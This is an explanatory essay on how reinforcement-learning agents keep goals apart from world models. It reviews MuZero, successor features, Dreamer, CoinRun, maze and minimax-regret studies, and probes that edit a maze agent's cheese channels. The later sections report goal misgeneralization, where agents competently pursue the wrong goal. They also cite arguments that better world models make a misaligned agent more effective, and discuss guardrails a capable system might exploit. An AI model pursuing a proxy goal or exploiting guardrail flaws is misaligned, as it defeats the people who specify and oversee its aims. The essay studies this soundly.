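MuZero generalizes much better to unfamiliar surroundings than to unfamiliar tasks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested both. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, MuZero trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new levels with largely the same reward function. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), it scored 0.50, while a similar agent without a model scored 0.36. Adding a loss that trained the model to predict its own future hidden states raised MuZero's score to 0.64.

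The new tasks came from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 77.2 per cent of attempts at those tasks but only 17.7 per cent of attempts at new ones. Adding image reconstruction, which had helped with new levels, raised the success rate on new tasks only to 18.5 per cent.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for this result. The training data came from behaviour aimed at the old tasks, and the old rewards may have led the model to overemphasize features that mattered for them. The agent also had to discover the new reward. This last reason makes the result hard to interpret, because even an agent with a perfect world model would fail if it didn't know what to aim for. It is fairer to tell the agent the new reward. Researchers have since run tests this way on several kinds of system, many of them built with a change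 of reward in mind.

### Predicting features instead of rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method for worlds where the reward changes but the transitions stay the same. It describes each state by a list of features φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s′) = w₁ × φ₁(s′) + w₂ × φ₂(s′) + …

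For each policy it has practised, the agent learns successor features ψ, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to encounter. Multiplying them by the same weights gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = w₁ × ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ × ψ₂(s, a) + …

This works because a discounted total of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the discounted totals. The weights specify the objective separately from ψ, which represents what the policy leads to.

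In the corridor, let the two features be arriving at the food and arriving at the water, and suppose the agent has practised "always left" and "always right". From B, it has learned these numbers:

| First action, then policy | ψ for food | ψ for water | Q, weights 10 and 5 | Q, weights 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then always left | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right, then always left | 0.729 | 0 | 7.29 | 0 |
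| Left, then always right | 0 | 0.729 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Right, then always right | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

While the food is good, the highest Q-value is 9, so the agent goes left. When the food spoils, the agent's owner changes the first weight to 0. The highest Q-value is now 4.5, and the agent walks to the water without any new learning. If it had practised only "always left", both Q-values would be 0 and it would have no reason to prefer either direction.

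Barreto and colleagues use the term generalized policy improvement for choosing the best action across all practised policies. They prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as any of the old ones, provided the predictions are accurate. It can also do better. Suppose the designers included a third feature, arriving in B, and now give it a weight of 1 and the others 0. From B, going left and then following "always right" brings the agent back to B on its second step, so the Q-value is 0.9. Going right and then following "always left" has the same Q-value. From A or C, the best action is to step back to B. The agent therefore keeps returning to B indefinitely, although both policies it practised lead straight out of the corridor. The value agent with the hungry and thirsty settings could not do this.

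One of the method's two well-known weaknesses is that its knowledge of the world is tied to its policies, so a change in the transitions damages that knowledge. If somebody shuts a door between A and B, the map agent needs two corrections, one for each side. The successor-feature agent has twelve predictions, one for each of the six actions under each of the two policies, and six of them are now wrong. In B it still calculates 9 for going left, so it pushes against the door while the water is two steps away. Carvalho and colleagues explain that successor features don't store individual transitions, so one change makes several predictions wrong, as it does with stored Q-values.

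The other weakness is that some rewards are not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Suppose squares A, B and C have temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, temperature is the only feature, and the new aim is to be in the square closest to 20 degrees. A positive weight makes C the best square and a negative weight makes A the best, but no weight makes B the best. Adding temperature squared as a second feature solves this. With weights of 40 and −1, A and C are each worth 300 and B is worth 400. But the agent then has to learn to predict the new feature under every policy.

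Designers usually choose the features by hand. An agent can also learn them, often by making their weighted sum match the rewards it has received, but then the old rewards determine which features it learns. If lamps never affected those rewards, the agent may have no feature for them.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid choosing features for particular rewards. A network B turns each state into a short list of numbers. A second network, F, takes a state, an action and a list z that specifies a policy. Training adjusts both until multiplying F(s, a, z) by B(s′), entry by entry, and adding up the results gives an estimate of how often the agent will visit s′, with later visits counting for less. (The estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the training data.) When a reward function arrives, the agent computes

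z = average of r(s′) × B(s′) over the states in the data

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The second line follows from the first because a policy's value is the sum over all states of each state's reward times the expected number of visits to it. The policy specified by z takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training covers a wide range of z and uses no rewards, so the agent has a policy for a new reward function as soon as someone supplies it, without searching or practising.

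If the networks were exact, these policies would be optimal for every reward function. In practice, B is too short a list to preserve every difference between states, so the agent treats two rewards alike if they differ only in details that B omits. Closing a door makes F wrong, just as it does with successor features.

### Learning behaviour in imagination

Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, keeps an explicit world model that predicts one step at a time. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, summarize how it works. Like MuZero's model, Dreamer's predicts how a hidden state changes after each action. It learns from recorded experience by minimizing

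image error + reward error + continuation error + hidden-state error

The first term compares a reconstruction of the current image with the real one. The next two concern the predicted reward and whether the episode continues. The last compares the predicted hidden state with the one the model computes after seeing the next image.

Two more networks, an actor and a critic, learn behaviour entirely inside the world model. The actor chooses actions in imagined sequences of 15 steps, and the critic predicts the total reward that will follow. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher totals. Training them does not change the world model.

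Dreamer's world model therefore depends less on reward than MuZero's does. If lamps are visible in the images, leaving them out of the hidden state increases the image error, even if they have never affected the reward. But the reward error also shapes the hidden state, so the model's content still depends partly on the old reward. That reward also affects the model indirectly through the data, as it did with the map that covered only the route to the food.

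Reconstructing images also has a drawback, because the image error counts every pixel, relevant or not, and a small but crucial object may contribute little to it. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the background of control tasks with unrelated videos, Dreamer's model mostly represented the videos and sometimes missed what the task required. Their variant, MuDreamer, learns by predicting rewards, values and the agent's past actions instead of from the image error, and it performed better with the distracting videos. However, like MuZero's model, it may leave out information that a new task needs.

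To give a trained Dreamer a new reward, an engineer can keep the world model and replace the reward head, actor and critic. The new actor and critic can train on rollouts simulated by the world model, without further interaction with the environment. But the new reward head needs examples, so someone has to label the recorded experience with the new rewards.

### Exploring before there is a task

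Plan2Explore, by Ramanan Sekar and colleagues (2020), applies this procedure to an agent that has never been given a task. It trains several predictors of the next hidden state and rewards the agent for reaching situations in which their predictions differ. The agent plans in imagination to find such situations, visits them, and adds the results to its training data. Once the agent is given a task, a new actor and critic learn it inside the finished model.

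Rewarding disagreement among predictors has an advantage over rewarding prediction errors. If a lamp flickers at random, a predictor will keep making errors however long the agent watches the lamp. But with enough data, all the predictors learn that the lamp is on half the time. They then agree, so the agent gets no further reward for watching.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 objectives of this general kind. Some reward curiosity, some reward visits to rarely seen states, and others reward the agent for having distinguishable effects on the world. During exploration, the researchers kept task rewards from influencing the world model. The reward head learned from these rewards but could not alter the model, and the exploring policy never received them. A separate actor and critic then learned the task in imagination, and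 the researchers tested them before the agent had practised the task in the real environment.

The results depended greatly on the environment. On 25 simulated control tasks, with readings from the body's sensors as input, many of the objectives matched the scores of agents trained on the task. Craftax was a harder test. In this game, the player gathers resources and crafts tools, and many achievements depend on earlier ones. The best exploring agent reached only 51 per cent of the task-trained score there, and many objectives that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks no longer did.

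Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to Craftax's need for memory and complex planning. Exploration may also be an obstacle. A walking robot encounters much of the relevant physics as soon as it moves, but a player who never makes a pickaxe collects no data on what a pickaxe does. A world model trained without the task's reward can still lack information that the task requires. What it learns also depends on the objective that guided exploration, as the differences between the 24 objectives show.

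In a second test, the researchers kept the world model and the recorded experience, replaced the reward head, actor and critic with new ones, and let the agent practise Craftax for 500,000 steps. The best agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. An agent without the exploration phase needed about 3.11 million steps to reach the same score. But exploration had taken 5 million steps, so for a single task it used more experience than it saved. If a second task benefited equally, the two tasks would take 6 million steps in total with exploration and 6.22 million without it. Some of the benefit may have come from the recorded experience rather than the world model.

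In Craftax, increasing training in imagination from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved behaviour before practice but made later adaptation worse. With 500,000 updates, behaviour before practice improved no further and adaptation became considerably worse. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model was accurate for familiar states but poor for those needed to make further progress, so the actor's behaviour became fixed around what the model already covered.

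In these experiments, the researchers decided when exploration ended and the task began. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, set a harder goal. Their agent must acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful, then apply it later in the same uninterrupted lifetime. This ability is one of ten properties they want in a single agent, and they know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten together.

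### A reward written in symbols

Relabelling old experience would be unnecessary if an engineer could write the new reward directly into the agent. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, changed Dreamer to make this possible. Their designers first choose some symbols, such as the agent's row and column in a grid. A small network reads the probabilities of these symbols from the hidden state, and a reward function that the designers write by hand uses only the symbols. The probability of receiving reward r in hidden state h is

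P(r | h) = Σ P(r | symbols) × P(symbols | h)

where the sum runs over all combinations of symbols. If the goal is row 2, column 4, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.8 to that row and 0.9 to that column, the predicted probability of reaching the goal is 0.72. To move the goal, an engineer replaces the two coordinates and retrains nothing.

Tamassia and colleagues trained agents on a single goal in five environments: two grids of four rooms, two three-dimensional versions of such rooms, and Sokoban. They then changed the goal and had the agents plan with a tree search, at three levels of difficulty in each environment. Agents given the correct symbols for every state during training succeeded in 75.6 per cent of attempts, and those given them for only a few important places succeeded in 69.6 per cent. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so the limited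 search probably caused most of the failures. It examined 256 positions per step and had no learned policy to guide it. Even the fully supervised agents never solved the hardest task in the larger three-dimensional rooms.

The agents did better when they trained a new actor and critic in imagination. With full supervision and a fixed world model, they adapted to all five new tasks almost immediately. The ordinary Dreamer, which learned a new reward head from relabelled experience, failed on all five. When its whole world model could change as well, it succeeded only in the smaller grid. However, Dreamer had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or in Sokoban, so its failure on the new tasks there may have nothing to do with the change of reward.

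The new reward can be any function of the symbols, including "as close as possible to 20 degrees", which a weighted sum of temperatures can't express. It can't depend on anything without a symbol, so if the designers listed only coordinates, they can't write a reward for the lamps, even though the hidden state may contain them. The symbols must also mean what the designers think they mean. Without supervision, a network trained on one goal only has to distinguish that goal from the other squares, which it may label arbitrarily. Moving the goal to one of those squares would then send the agent to the wrong place.

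Engineers know where these agents' objective is located and can change it. The objective is therefore separate from the world model in design and, for goals that the symbols cover, under intervention. The two are not fully separate in content, because errors in predicting the old reward adjusted the hidden state during training.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

An engineer can also specify a goal by giving the agent an image of it. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, controls a robot arm this way. Its image encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting representations of missing parts. A second network then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings how actions change those representations. Neither stage used a reward. Given a goal image, the system searches for actions that it predicts will lead to a representation close to the image's.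 In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and placed objects successfully about 65 to 80 per cent of the time when it was also given intermediate goal images.

Replacing the goal image changes the aim without changing any weights. But an image only shows how things should look at the end, so it cannot express a preference for moving slowly or for avoiding a spill on the way. The engineer also needs a picture of the desired result.

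The networks of V-JEPA 2-AC were trained without a reward, but people usually record robot data while pursuing some goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) examines how this affects a world model. One training task was Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, and the recordings came from experts at this task. The researchers then gave the trained models new goals in the same environment. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it has to place the block across the mark to form a plus sign, and in the antigoal task it has to push the block away from the mark.

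The positions, angles and actions in the new tasks each lay within the range of the training data, as the researchers confirmed with statistical checks. Only their combinations were unusual. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts when models planned towards these goals:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
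| Push-T | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Antigoal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

The first three models work from images. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM failed most attempts at Avoid-T, although moving around a block is easier than pushing it into place. A predictor that received exact positions instead of images solved Avoid-T every time, which means much of the difficulty there came from how the models represented images. But this predictor did worse on Stack-T and the antigoal task, which require pushing the block in unfamiliar ways.

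Nam and colleagues explain how a model can predict its training data perfectly and still be useless for a new goal. Suppose the only recordings of the corridor show an agent that always walks left. A model that predicts "from B, the agent arrives in A" is right every time, even if it ignores the agent's action. When its owner asks for a route to the water, it predicts that going right from B also leads to A. To look for this fault, they kept the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with others and measured how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less in regions where the original goal had left the experts little choice.

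The Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to infer each action from the hidden states before and after it. This discourages the model from ignoring the effects of actions and may explain why it did as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but it did not prevent the drop on Stack-T. According to Nam and colleagues, training data need not cover every combination if each part of the next state depends on only a few things. The agent's movement through empty space depends on its own position and action, wherever the block is, so a model that has learned this rule can apply it to new combinations. Pushing is harder because the result depends on the exact positions of both the agent and the block.

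AnyGoal therefore complements the exploration experiments. Even when the reward is left out of a model's loss, what the model learns still depends on an aim if that aim determined which actions the data contain.

### Proposals to keep the parts apart

Some researchers want to build this separation into much more capable systems. In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent with separate modules for perception, the world model, action and cost. The cost module has two parts. Designers set the intrinsic cost, which scores how undesirable a state is, and learning never alters it. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent uses its world model to search for actions with a low predicted total cost. V-JEPA 2-AC, which LeCun helped develop, implements part of this plan, using the distance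 to the goal image as its cost.

The critic is the weak point because it can be wrong in situations outside its training, and a change in the intrinsic cost makes it outdated, just as a change of reward does to MuZero's value head. A defender of the design can reply that the critic is replaceable. Tamassia and colleagues' agents trained new critics inside a fixed world model and adapted quickly, at least in small environments. But retraining the critic works only where the world model is accurate, and designers still have to decide which intrinsic cost to write. LeCun proposes to address that problem by adding further costs as guardrails and improving them through testing, as engineers do with other machines. Skeptics doubt that testing will reveal every flaw before a highly capable system exploits one.

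Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by proposing a system with no aims of its own. Their Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and a second component that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would give each theory a probability according to how well it explains the data, rather than choosing the one that best serves a goal. Given the recordings of an agent that always walks left, it should keep both the theory that going right leads to C and the theory that every action leads to A, and report that it is uncertain.

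One objection is that accurate answers are enough to build an agent, since someone could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people may build agents anyway, and propose using the Scientist AI to restrain them. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and block it if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. The aim would then lie outside the predictor, in the definition of harm and the choice of limit. This works only if people use the guardrail and its probabilities are sound. No computer can weigh every theory that fits a large body of data, so neural networks would have to approximate the calculation, and an approximation that dropped the correct theory could make the system confident that a dangerous action is safe.

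## End-to-end policies in changed environments

An end-to-end policy has no reward table or goal image that an engineer could replace, but researchers can investigate what it has learned by changing its environment. They choose two goals that required the same behaviour throughout training, such as reaching a coin and reaching the place where the coin always lay, and then make them require different behaviour, in this case by moving the coin. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal shows goal misgeneralization, while one that gets stuck or wanders about has lost its competence.

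### A coin, some cheese and too many keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. Their networks received only the screen image and trained without a world model.

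| Game | Training | Test | Typical behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place | Runs to the right end |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the corner |
| Maze, second version | Yellow line in a random place | Red line and yellow gem | Goes to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

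In the second maze, the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and training gave the agent no evidence of which they wanted. In the last game, each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward, so half the keys in the test were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

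A coin often lies on the way to the right end, so an agent can collect it by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a script that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. It may also have been weakly drawn to the coin, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

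When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more variety improved the results further. The first maze required more variety. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region, but the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

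Armstrong and colleagues also redirected a trained CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards from the new levels. Their company's proprietary method compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person chose the coin reward, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps, 0.05 per cent of its original training. It then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The agent's existing skill evidently helped with the new goal. But the researchers had to train the agent further, so the result does not show that the network had a separate goal they could have replaced.

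### Does the failure reveal two parts?

Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding the reward. A network that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal after its environment changes may not store the two separately.

The value agent in the corridor shows why this doesn't follow. If somebody swaps the food and the water, the agent still walks straight to the left end, where it now finds water worth 5 instead of food worth 10. It looks to an observer like a competent agent with the wrong goal, but its six Q-values contain no separate goal. Its skill survived because the swap didn't change the route to the left end.

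A CoinRun network could likewise have learned a single set of situation-specific habits: jump at a gap, avoid a monster, otherwise go right. Moving the coin changes none of the situations that trigger these habits. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent at the end of a level, jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it. A habit of moving right explains this at least as well as a goal of reaching the end, which the agent has already achieved. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar failure in a decision tree, a policy made of explicit yes-or-no tests that people can read. The tree solved a grid in which the goal and the lava never moved, but it had not learned the general task of reaching the goal and avoiding lava.

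Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for goal-directedness. It compares how likely the observed path would be for an agent seeking some goal and for a "device" that follows fixed rules. They tried it on artificial paths in a grid. When the goal moved and the path still led to its old location, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent. However, the devices in this experiment responded only to the type of cell directly in front of them. A table with an arrow for every square, all leading to the old location, would produce the same path, so the test would classify it as an agent too.

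The agent's behaviour in the mazes is harder to explain by simple habits, because it has to find its way through a new maze each time. In the first version, it may have learned to do this only for the top right corner. In the second, it had practised reaching a line anywhere in the maze, and it then reached a gem of an unfamiliar shape. This suggests that the network has a general skill of finding routes and applies it to whatever looks most like the old goal. But the value agent with the hungry and thirsty settings also changed direction when its input changed, and it had no separate goal inside. Researchers have since looked for a separate goal inside a network trained on the first version of the maze.

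Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some for one goal and the others for two goals in succession. They then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from its training. They gave each object a single score, with a higher score meaning that the agent was more likely to choose it. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairs not used to calculate them. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

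The agents' choices therefore have a simple structure, but it need not come from a stored goal. The scores may measure how strongly each object activates the parts of the network that learned to recognize the training goal. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour. Details of perception and training can therefore apparently determine which goal an agent seems to have.

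### Two outputs that favour different things

Langosco and colleagues use networks with a policy head and a value head on a shared trunk. Training makes an action more likely if its outcome is better than the value head's prediction. At test time, only the policy head controls the agent.

The researchers compared what the two heads had learned to favour in CoinRun. The value output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and across 950 images a coin's presence made no discernible difference to it. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The value output was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right.

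If the trunk contained one goal that both heads used, we would expect the heads to agree. Their disagreement is evidence against a shared goal, but it is not conclusive, because no wall was permeable during training and the heads never needed to agree about what lies beyond one. The network might also contain a goal that only the policy head uses. In either case, reading the value output to find out what the agent is pursuing could give the wrong answer.

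### A better map to the wrong place

Goal misgeneralization is easier to interpret when the agent has separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model will probably make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the agent also becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

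Suppose the food in the corridor has spoiled, but the map agent's reward table still gives it a value of 10. Suppose also that the agent's map swaps left and right in every square. From B, the agent tries to reach the food, but goes right by mistake and reaches the water, which earns it 5. If its owner corrects only the map, the agent goes to the spoiled food and earns nothing.

Ngo and colleagues define goals so that model-free networks can have them too. By their definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An explicit reward model can represent such a goal, and so can anything in a network's weights and activations that plays the same role. A CoinRun agent that predicts where its actions lead and prefers those that end at the wall meets the definition, but one that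 has only learned to press "right" does not, even if the two always behave alike.

Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how much existing model-free policies plan in this way. They expect such planning to become more common because it makes efficient use of limited data and helps with long tasks. Their definition, like that of a mesa-optimizer, does not require that the goal be removable. Even in an agent designed to plan, goals and competence can be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs some competence to evaluate a proposed target, because it has to judge whether and how it could reach that target.

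### Looking for the levels that expose the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, missing it earns 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result may therefore produce this agent, even though it earns 0 when the cheese is never in the corner.

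The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. If the share of levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one is no larger than the performance shortfall that training tolerates, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal perfectly. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't predict whether training will find it.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that selects levels by the agent's regret:

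regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

For the agent that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't. The adversary therefore keeps selecting levels where the cheese is elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese. A minimax regret policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. The second theorem shows that if the agent observes the whole level and training comes within ε of this minimum, the agent's return is at most ε below the best possible on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

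Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels exposed it. In the third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent in the cheese-in-the-corner world. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score for each, was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

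In practice, the best possible score may be unknown. In the keys and chests environment, training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when the adversary had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, because the agent rarely earned high scores on levels with few chests. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them. It corrects the goal by changing what the whole network trains on, so it can work whether or not the network has a separable goal.

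### Why predicting value can harm a policy

Designers can also give the policy and the value function separate networks instead of a shared trunk. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use two levels of the Procgen game Ninja to explain why this matters. Both levels begin with essentially the same scene, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one, and the correct action in both is to move right. A typical agent reaches the goal, worth 10, in 24 steps in the black level and 50 in the blue one. With a discount of 0.999, the opening scene is therefore worth about 9.77 in the black level and 9.52 in the blue one.

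The background is the only part of the scene that indicates which value is correct. To predict both values, the network has to learn that a black background means a short level, which is useless in new levels. If the policy and value function share a trunk, this false clue can also influence the choice of actions.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained two networks. One predicts value, and the other chooses actions and predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. In the corridor, going right from B has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71 under the best policy. In Ninja, wasting a step lowers the return by about 0.01 in either level, so memorizing the background does little to help the network predict advantages. Another version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network to discard information about which of two scenes in a level came first.

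Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, had found a different compromise. Their method, PPG, also uses two networks, but after every 32 rounds of policy training it trains the policy network to predict values, with a penalty for changing its choice of actions. In the table, a standard agent with a shared trunk scores 100. Each agent trained on 200 levels of each of 16 games:

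| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| Separate networks, policy network predicts advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on familiar levels and the other two did better on new ones, as the Ninja example would suggest. In a comparison on four games, performance on new levels also fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even with a separate value network. Raileanu and Fergus also report that agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately and did better on new levels. This result is weaker evidence, because more training levels also make memorization harder and improve generalization for other reasons.

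Value prediction also gives a network a steadier learning signal than occasional rewards do, and Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing what the network learns from it with the policy was critical in Procgen. The problem seems to be how value errors adjust the shared trunk, more than the sharing itself. A single-network version of PPG worked almost as well, provided that value errors could not alter the trunk while the policy was learning. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulated robots. Training collapsed when both the policy and value outputs adjusted a shared trunk, but was stable when only the policy output did.

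### What separate networks encode

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what policy and value networks learn when they share no layers. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The table shows how the information in each network differed from that in a shared trunk, for a standard agent in Procgen:

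| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Which internal states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of an inspector on an assembly line, who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. An ideal policy network needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and neither helps predict the next part. An ideal value network has to track how many parts remain, because each offers another reward, but knowing this number doesn't help determine whether the current part is defective.

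In experiments by Garcin and colleagues, the agent with separate networks outperformed one with a shared trunk and four times as many parameters. But Cobbe and colleagues found that full separation did much worse in the same set of games, so the benefit probably depends on details of the training. The value network also still affected the policy network, despite their separate weights. The policy network contained more information about future reward than the shared trunk had, although it never learned to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the value network's role as a benchmark, which influenced the situations the agent visited. The screen images the agent collected contained more information about value, and the policy network extracted about 90 per cent of it, a similar share to the shared trunk.

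The value network and the policy network each combine the agent's aim with its knowledge of the environment. The value network had much more information than the policy network about which states follow one another, and its output combines this knowledge with the reward. In the corridor, B's value of 9 becomes wrong if the food spoils or if somebody shuts the door to it. The policy's choice of "left" also depends on both the reward and the route, so after either change the owner would have to retrain both networks.

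## Inside trained game-playing networks

Retraining a network to change its goal is slow. If a few of its activations determine that goal, someone could edit those instead. Researchers have studied the activations of networks that play a maze game, Sokoban or chess. They often begin by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the activations. They then change activations during a run to test whether the network uses that information.

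### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five region of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

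Distances in the maze partly predict the agent's choice. The agent is more likely to reach cheese that is close to the corner or to the fork where the routes split. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of mazes. One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to an agent that has to walk round the walls. The network may therefore respond to cheese that looks close even when the route to it is long. The evidence for this is weak, because the formula was still right in 81.7 per cent of mazes when that distance was left out.

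About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so each grid preserves the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 40 per cent figure may understate the channels' influence, because a false cheese position can require the same first step as the true one. The 11 per cent figure suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

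A broader measurement gave a less clear result. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. The same replacement in 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively. The original 11 channels matter more than the random ones, but on this measure much of their effect does not depend on where the cheese is.

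Mini and colleagues then wrote a false cheese into the network by hand. They set one activation, out of 32,768 at this stage of the network, to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well such edits work, they removed the real cheese and took the probabilities of all n steps on the direct route to a chosen square:

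(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a typical probability per step. Averaged over all squares in mazes of 13 by 13, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Neither number is the chance of arriving. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1.3 per cent of the time. With 0.695, it would do so about 2.6 per cent of the time. (It can also arrive after a detour.)

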